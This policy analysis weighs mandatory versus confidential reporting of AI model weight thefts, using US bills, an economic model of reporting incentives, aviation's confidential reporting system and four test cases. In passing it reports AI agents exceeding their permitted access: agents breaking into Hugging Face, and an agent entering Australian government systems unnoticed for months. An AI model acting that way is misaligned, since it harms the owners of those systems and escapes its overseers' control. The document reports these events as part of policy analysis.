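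Moran's chances may still be better than they were. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have also signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

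A reporting law would need more than Democratic votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If the president vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him:

- 290 of 435 votes in the House, or up to 31 more than the Democrats have
- 67 of 100 votes in the Senate, or 11 more than they have

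A Republican author might therefore be an advantage, and so might the fact that Trump's own task force has demanded reports.

The main alternative is the FRONTIER Act, which would require reports of stolen weights even if the theft had not yet caused an injury. It grew out of a draft that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. The draft ran to nearly 270 pages and would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), it would also have renewed the 2015 information-sharing act and overridden state laws on AI models for three years.

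The override of state laws was part of the draft's appeal to some Republicans, and Trahan has been narrowing it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one and expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If only Democrats support the bill, it will be harder to get past the Senate and the president than Moran's shorter bill, which deals only with reporting.

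Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, proposed a third House bill in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that AI companies would have to report technological incidents or failures to the government. With both provisions in one bill, a developer might hesitate to report stolen weights because officials could respond by shutting down its product.

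In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a database for companies to report AI security and safety incidents voluntarily. The bill lapsed at the end of that year. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a government testing programme and hand over weights and technical details on request. That bill is mainly about what models can do, and giving officials a copy of the weights would not alert them to a theft.

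The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop security standards for the AI systems it buys. The standards must cover theft of those systems and procedures for reporting incidents, and the department is to apply them through its contracts. They could eventually give some developers a binding duty to report incidents, but only for systems the department has bought.

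### The four cases

The table compares the voluntary sharing recommended in the October guidance, the process Michael is designing, and the Moran bill. The entries for Michael's process assume that "breaches" and "hacks" have their ordinary meanings.

| Case | Sharing with NIST and the NSA | Michael's process | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights of an unreleased model | Outside the guidance | Probably included | Report within 7 days, if the model is designated |
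| 2. Design information from an internal forum | Outside the guidance | Probably included | Probably no report |
| 3. Weights and customer account records | Outside the guidance | Probably included | Report about the weights within 7 days, if the model is designated |
| 4. Training methods held by a contractor | Outside the guidance | Unclear | Probably no report |

A developer in case 1 that discovered the theft on Monday 1 March 2027 would have until Monday 8 March to report it under the Moran bill. If it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, its report to the AI Office would be due by Saturday 6 March.

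Case 2 depends on how Michael defines a breach. If he limits the process to incidents "involving models", the phrase Aydogan uses for the October demand, a developer could argue that a hacker who read a staff forum had not touched a model. OpenAI's executives could have argued this in 2023. A definition based on unauthorised access to a developer's confidential technical information would rule out that argument.

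Under the Moran bill, the report in case 3 would have to mention the weights. State law would still separately govern the notice to customers about their account records. The 2015 act requires a company to remove personal information not directly related to the threat before sharing anything, so the customers' records should not end up in the government's files merely because the same intruder took them.

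In case 4, the Moran bill would not apply to Mercor, because it does not develop frontier models. Mercor did not sign the White House accord either, and the task force has so far focused on the companies that did. But while the 2015 act is in force, it protects information sharing between private companies, so a contractor in Mercor's position can warn every developer it works for about the tampered code and describe what the hackers took, without being liable for the warning itself. The contractor would still have to respect its confidentiality agreements when describing one customer's methods to another.

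## Whether a confidential report to security agencies can fill the gap

The process that Emil Michael is designing would carry reports from AI developers to the government, and nothing that officials have announced would make those reports public. Many people would think that is enough. A stolen model threatens national security more than it threatens any customer, so the agencies that protect national security should hear about it, and perhaps nobody else needs to. This argument rests on four premises:

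- Security agencies can act on a theft of weights in ways the public cannot, by identifying the attacker, warning other developers and adjusting defences.
- Publicity would help attackers or spread the secret.
- Companies will report candidly if their reports stay confidential.
- Everyone who needs to know about a theft will learn enough through the agencies.

The argument needs all four premises, although one that is only partly true might still justify temporary secrecy or withholding some details.

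Much of the research on AI incident reporting concerns harm that models cause, not the theft of models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) explicitly excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise a system. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) is more relevant because it treats frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation, and proposes a legal duty to report. But that duty would apply after deployment, so it would probably not cover the unreleased model in case 1. Most of the evidence on confidential reports of theft therefore comes from other kinds of intrusion and other industries.

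### What agencies can do with a report

A developer investigating a theft can see its own logs, but an intelligence agency may have seen the same server or malicious code in a dozen other intrusions, and may be able to intercept the thief's communications. In 2023, the FBI might have been able to confirm or correct what OpenAI's executives believed about their hacker. Identifying a thief does not recover the weights, but the government can then impose sanctions or bring charges. It also learns whose data centres to watch, since the thief needs computing power to run the model.

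Agencies can also warn other developers. Suppose hackers copy developer A's weights through a flaw in software that developers B and C also use. A gives an agency the address of the server that received the file, and the agency passes it on to B and C without naming A. C searches its logs and finds that a large file went from its own systems to the same server four months earlier, in a theft nobody had noticed.

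Developers could exchange such warnings themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement to do so among a group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, worrying capabilities, and threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models. Little is known about how the companies use it, and a company may not want to tell its closest competitors that its best model has been stolen.

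A government has its clearest advantage over the public in adjusting defences, because it can arrange fixes that a customer who read about a theft could not. In October 2025, on the day F5 announced that hackers had taken some of its source code, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to find their F5 products and install updates. Officials could respond similarly to the theft of a model, because the developer would still have its own copy. If the model were unusually good at finding flaws in power-grid software, they could ask the developer to run it on that software and tell grid operators what to fix before the thief could exploit the flaws.

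A developer can't report a theft until it notices it. Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, and an idea that leaks through a conversation leaves nothing in the logs. A developer can also fail to notice what its own systems do. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report, describes how an OpenAI agent gained access in June 2026 to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August. A skilled hacker trying to hide might well go unnoticed for longer.

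The agencies also need people who understand the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists conditions under which reporting systems work well, including a shared interest between regulators and industry, staff to review the reports, and delivery to people who can use them. Theft of weights meets the first condition unusually well, because the developer and the government both want to catch the thief.

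Whether the agencies have enough qualified staff is more doubtful. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026, Dean Ball wrote that the centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy and now has ties to OpenAI, though he says the essay does not give the company's views. The NSA and the FBI have far more money and experience, but they are strongest at tracing hackers, and judging what a stolen model can do takes different skills.

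An agency may also have reasons not to pass on what it learns, such as wanting to keep watching the thief or to use the same flaw in its own operations. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only in 2017, after losing control of its hacking tool. Microsoft issued a fix, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers that had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. So agencies can act on a report in ways the public can't, but only if someone detects the theft, and a company's duty to report does not oblige the agency to warn anyone.

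### What secrecy protects

Publicity can lead other intruders to try the same route. It also alerts potential buyers of the model and the thief, who can then move the file or destroy evidence.

The first two dangers fade once the developer has fixed the flaw and investigators have finished their work. They therefore justify secrecy for weeks or months, but not permanent secrecy about the fact that a theft occurred. US securities law allows a roughly similar period, since the Attorney General can delay a filing for up to 120 days. Potential buyers may stay interested for longer, but a thief who wants to sell the model will be looking for them anyway.

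The case for permanent secrecy is stronger for design information, at least about its content, because disclosure would show competitors what to look for. But few readers need to know which ideas the intruder read. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Brass and colleagues, addresses concerns about intellectual property with "differential disclosure", in which different recipients get different amounts of detail. An agency might learn which method the intruder read about and how they got in, while the public learned only that confidential research was taken, and when.

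A confidential report can also be stolen from the agency that receives it. In January 2024, hackers used flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software to enter CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held the security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses that a federal programme had required chemical plants to file. CISA said that the data was encrypted and that it had found no evidence that the hackers took any. It notified the companies in June.

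CISA would also receive the reports under CIRCIA, and a foreign intelligence service would want a collection of full reports on stolen weights. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the technical details on the developer's premises and keeping only a summary, although this would make incidents harder to compare. They could also let the developer fix the flaw before submitting the full account, which would then be worth less to a thief.

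### A model of the decision to report

Companies lose less by reporting an intrusion if the report is confidential. Whether that is enough to get them to report depends on what happens to companies that keep quiet. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015; journal version 2016) analyzes this question with a mathematical model.

Laube and Böhme's model has two firms and a regulator. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report a breach to an authority. Spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A breach at one firm can spread to the other, and the authority uses reports to advise firms on how to protect themselves. The firm that reports gains nothing from its own report and bears "disclosure costs", such as paperwork and lost reputation if the authority makes the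 breach public.

If these costs are above zero and nobody checks, neither firm reports, however large the fine is on paper. The regulator therefore audits firms at random. A firm that an audit catches hiding a breach has to pay the disclosure costs after all, plus the fine. Let *q* be the disclosure costs, *S* the fine and *a* the probability of an audit, which in the model always finds the breach. Reporting costs no more than silence when:

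*q* ≤ *a* × (*q* + *S*), which is the same as *a* ≥ *q* ÷ (*q* + *S*).

Here is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A developer finds that someone has copied its weights. Reporting the theft would cost it $50 million in legal fees, lost business and delays. If it says nothing, there is a 5 per cent chance that the authorities will find out, and the fine is $1 million, the same as California's maximum. The expected fine is:

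5 per cent × $1 million = $50,000.

The developer would also have to bear the $50 million if the authorities found out, so the full expected cost of silence is:

5 per cent × ($50 million + $1 million) = $2.55 million.

Staying silent still costs the developer about $47 million less than reporting. At these costs, the developer would be indifferent only if the chance of discovery were 50 ÷ 51, or about 98 per cent.

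| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $2.55 million | Silence |
| Fine rises to $3 million | $50 million | $2.65 million | Silence |
| Fine rises to $950 million | $50 million | $50 million | Equal |
| Audits raise the chance of discovery to 50% | $50 million | $25.5 million | Silence |
| Chance of discovery 50%, fine $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | Equal |
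| Confidentiality and a liability limit cut the cost of reporting to $2 million | $2 million | $2.55 million | Reporting |
| Cost of reporting $10 million, chance of discovery 20%, fine $10 million | $10 million | $12 million | Reporting |

Tripling a small fine has almost no effect. To work by itself, a fine would have to be 950 times California's maximum. Audits work better, but they also need a substantial fine. Moderate changes to all three numbers together, as in the last row, achieve what none of those changes would achieve alone.

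The last two rows assume that a company caught hiding a theft gets no protection and pays the full $50 million. If the liability limit also covered companies that kept quiet, the expected cost of silence in the $2 million row would fall to 5 per cent of $3 million, or $150,000, and silence would again be cheaper than reporting. CISA's proposed rule has a similar weakness, because a company can wait until CISA asks and still keep its protections. In the example, waiting would cost it an average of 5 per cent of $2 million, or $100,000.

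Laube and Böhme were sceptical about such laws partly because they would require so many audits. If the disclosure costs, the direct costs and the fine were all equal, regulators would have to audit half of all firms. In Germany, which had 80,000 firms with over 50 employees, that meant more than 40,000 audits. Auditing half of the roughly 15 frontier AI companies in the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate would mean seven or eight. Each would be far more demanding than an ordinary audit, but a government could afford them.

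In Laube and Böhme's model, a reporting duty does the most good when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs are low, firms are good at detecting breaches, and the authority turns reports into useful advice. AI developers are exposed to one another's breaches through shared suppliers such as Mercor and shared software such as LiteLLM. Laube and Böhme had no evidence on whether authorities give useful advice and relied on an assumption. Their calculation also counts only losses to firms, which excludes harm to others, such as a hospital attacked with a stolen AI model. It therefore probably understates the value of reporting when what was stolen is dangerous.

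### Concealment and ignorance

An audit can find a theft that the developer didn't report, but in Laube and Böhme's model it can't show whether the developer hid the theft or never noticed it. They assumed that firms detect 80 per cent of successful breaches, which they considered optimistic.

Suppose there are ten thefts and every developer is honest. The developers detect eight and report them all. Audits of half the companies then uncover one of the other two. The only company that could be fined did not know about the theft. With a fine of $950 million and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, such a company would face the same expected cost of $50 million as one that lied.

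Fining only companies that knew about a theft would spare those that didn't, but it would also reward developers for not looking. Fining companies whether or not they knew would push developers to look harder. But in a companion model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) found that firms under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. That would be a bad trade-off for weights, because detecting a theft does not get the file back. Both results come from mathematical models, and nobody has measured the effect at AI developers.

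Real investigators have more evidence than an auditor in the model. They can see whether an engineer opened an alert, whether anyone wrote to the board, and whether the company paid the thief. In Uber's case, prosecutors had the false agreements that the hackers had signed. A duty to preserve logs and internal messages would help investigators tell concealment from ignorance. The law could then punish concealment heavily and judge a missed theft by whether the developer's security was adequate.

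### Attacks that listed companies withheld

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines what companies do when nobody is likely to find out about an attack. It compares attacks that listed US companies disclosed with attacks they knew about and withheld, but that someone else later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of the news for disclosed attacks, and by about 3.6 per cent for withheld ones. The fall was about 4.8 per cent when a company had known about the attack for at least 14 days.

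Amir and his co-authors conclude that managers tend to disclose minor attacks and withhold serious ones. They estimate that managers disclose when investors already think there is a 40 per cent chance that an attack has happened.

The larger fall might partly be punishment for the silence itself, but the difference remained when the researchers tried to adjust for that. Their data can't include attacks that never came to light, which may have been better hidden or less important. The study period also predates the SEC's adoption of Item 1.05, so listed companies may behave better now.

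These companies largely feared the reaction of investors, customers and the press, which a confidential report avoids as long as it doesn't leak. But if managers hold back the worst news when they have a choice, a voluntary channel will mostly receive reports of the least important incidents. The theft of an unreleased model is also easy to hide, because investors who have never heard of the model are unlikely to suspect that someone has stolen it.

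### Aviation's confidential reporting system

The best-known working system for confidential reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

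The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Few did, because the FAA could also take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, then took over collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. The FAA does not use them to punish people, except for accidents and crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports. It sends out safety alerts and publishes many of the reports in a public, searchable database.

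At a meeting of world leaders in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot scheme for AI incidents and used aviation as his example, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He wanted it to include near misses that existing reporting rules don't cover. For stolen weights, though, the comparison has limits:

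- A pilot usually knows that he flew at the wrong height, while a developer may not know that it has lost a file.
- NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. With about 15 frontier developers, a report without a name may still identify the company.
- Pilots report their own mistakes and protect their own licences. A developer's report comes from a company whose lawyers will have read every line.
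- The protection excludes accidents and crimes. Airlines have to report accidents, and an independent federal board investigates them and publishes its findings.

A blocked attempt to copy weights resembles the near misses that pilots report to NASA through a confidential, voluntary system. A completed theft is a crime, and the developer loses all control over the stolen copy. Aviation regulators would not leave an event like that to voluntary, confidential reporting.

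The choice of NASA also matters, because a developer would find it easier to trust an office that received reports but had no role in licensing or purchasing. The government departments that would receive reports about AI have other powers over the companies, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. Ball argued that an executive order establishing voluntary tests had in effect created compulsory licensing with no published requirements. Michael works at the Pentagon, which buys AI models and could switch suppliers after reading about a theft. The liability limit that the task force reportedly recommended in November concerns regulatory penalties, so it would not stop officials from delaying a developer's next release or cancelling a contract. Even an office without these powers would have to pass on urgent warnings, and officials elsewhere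 might guess where they came from.

### Who else needs to know

Allied governments need to know about a theft because the thief can use a stolen American model against anyone. They usually can't rely on their own laws to find out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious AI incidents and found only three provisions, two of them from the EU, that set both a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. In the Australian case, OpenAI told the government in mid-September, about a month after learning that its agent had been in government systems. Australia has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time.

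US agencies could pass what they learn to allies, and they already share a great deal with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Sharing with other allies is less certain, especially if an agency classifies the report. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States and its close allies share selected information on AI security incidents, and the EU's AI Act allows this. Wong's pilot scheme would start with common categories and a list of what to exchange, which might let countries tell each other that a theft has happened without sharing the sensitive details.

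The public's interest is harder to satisfy through agencies. Large developers publish frameworks that describe how they protect their weights, and customers, investors and voters have little else to judge that protection by. If every report stays secret, they can't distinguish a developer that has lost its weights twice from one that has never lost any, and voters can't tell whether existing laws are strict enough. Arnold and Llerena point out that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many of the most useful questions came from academics, critics and employees of competing companies, who could ask them only because the incident was public.

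A public investigation can add to a company's own account of an intrusion, as one did with Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the e-mail of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and outside experts, reported publicly in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, later realised that it had no evidence for this, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. The government was both Microsoft's customer and a victim of the attack, and knew about it from the start, but without the board's report the public would have had mainly Microsoft's version.

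The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would investigate the causes of significant AI incidents and make recommendations.

Supporters of confidential reports could accept all this and answer that the public can learn about thefts later, or in summary. Delayed publication is the stronger reply. If a developer discovered a theft on 1 March 2027 and the law allowed 120 days, the public would hear of it by 29 June, when the flaw that allowed the theft should be fixed. The law would have to set the deadline in advance and require someone outside the receiving agency to approve any extension. Otherwise officials who had bought the developer's products, or had failed to act on its report,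 could keep postponing publication.

Leaving companies' names out of summaries hides their identities less well in such a small industry. Suppose an agency announces that one of 15 frontier developers had its weights stolen last year. If journalists ask all 15, the 14 others can truthfully deny it, and journalists can identify the victim from its silence. The agency could combine several years in one summary, but the information would then arrive too late to be much use.

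The totals are also hard to interpret. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of incidents means little without the number of opportunities for them to occur. If reported thefts rise from one to two, security may have got worse, developers may have become better at noticing thefts, or more companies may have come under the duty. An agency could help by publishing how many developers the duty covers, how many audits it carried out and how many attempted thefts the developers blocked.

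Reports to legislators let them learn about thefts while they can still change the law, and the Moran bill would send the most serious cases to congressional leaders. But legislators can't easily persuade others with information they must keep secret. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He couldn't say what he meant, and the law stayed as it was until Edward Snowden leaked the details two years later. Reporting to legislators helps them check on the agencies, but it is a poor substitute for eventually telling the public.

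### Designs for a duty

A confidential report therefore makes sense as the first step, provided it is compulsory for the worst intrusions and the main facts become public later. Whether companies file these reports depends on the details of the duty.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) divides definitions of an AI incident into those that require actual harm, as most official ones do, and those that also cover events that could cause harm. If access to model weights triggered the duty to report, developers would not have to wait for harm to occur. The duty could cover access by any outsider, and by any insider who has probably copied the weights out of the developer's control. The developer should have to report an outsider's access even without proof of copying, because a skilled intruder may delete the logs that would prove it. An employee who only opens a file using out-of-date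 permissions would not trigger the duty.

Design information needs a higher threshold, since so much of it circulates in ordinary conversation. There are several ways to set one:

- A list of protected technologies, as in South Korea, is clear but goes out of date quickly.
- The trade-secrets test in the EU's rules for cloud providers covers nearly everything of value, including many small losses.
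- A test based on effect would cover, for example, methods that would let a rival train an equally good model with half the computing power. This gets closest to what matters, but the developer could argue about the estimate for months.
- A test based on location would cover any outsider's entry into the places where the developer keeps its complete training code and full instructions for building a model.

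The last option is probably the easiest to apply, because the developer knows on the first day which system the intruder entered. It would not cover the theft of a valuable idea from an ordinary discussion forum. A developer might also be tempted to keep its secrets outside the listed systems, so an auditor would have to check the list.

The first notice should be short. Within 72 hours, a developer can usually say what it believes the intruder reached, when it discovered the intrusion, whether the intruder is still inside, and whom to call. It often can't yet say who the intruder was or how they got in. If the law requires a complete account at once, the developer will either delay or guess. A full report could follow once the developer has closed the flaw, with a fixed deadline so that an ongoing investigation can't delay it indefinitely.

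An annual statement, unlike a reporting deadline that starts at discovery, would give developers a reason to look for thefts. Each year, after an outside auditor searched the logs, a senior officer would have to certify that the company knew of no unreported theft. A company that had concealed one would have to lie to the government, which is a crime, and the officer who signed would be personally at risk of prosecution. The requirement would raise both the chance of discovery and the penalty for concealment, but would have little effect on a developer that searched honestly and found nothing.

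Near misses call for gentler treatment than completed thefts. According to Hoefer, a paper on frontier AI incident reporting by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. For weights, a near miss might be a large transfer that a firewall stopped halfway. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports of the most serious events and keep reports of near misses voluntary. Near misses could then have something like the protection pilots have, since the company has lost nothing and learning from the incident is more useful than fining the company. After a completed theft, a narrower protection seems right. The authorities would not use the report itself as evidence, but they could still act on what they found independently.

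The table compares three triggers. The combined design in the last column uses access for weights and location for design information.

| Case | Injury required | Any loss of confidential technical information | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights of an unreleased model | No report until someone is hurt | Report | Report |
| 2. Design information from an internal forum | No report | Report, along with many trivial leaks | Voluntary report, unless the forum held complete training code or instructions |
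| 3. Weights and customer account records | No report until someone is hurt | Report about the weights | Report about the weights |
| 4. Training methods held by a contractor | No report | Report | Report, if the contractor held complete methods |

In case 4, the combined design works only if the duty covers both companies. The contractor would have to report the break-in to the developer and the agency immediately, and the developer would then explain what the material was worth.

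Case 2 remains the hardest. The hacker who entered OpenAI's forum in 2023 never reached the systems where the company built its models, so even the combined design would probably have let OpenAI decide whether to report the intrusion. A lower threshold would have covered it, but would also have produced more reports of leaks than any agency has the staff to read. For cases like this, a protected voluntary report may be the most that a workable law can offer. The company would still decide whether to send it, but the FBI would at least have a chance to check who the hacker was.
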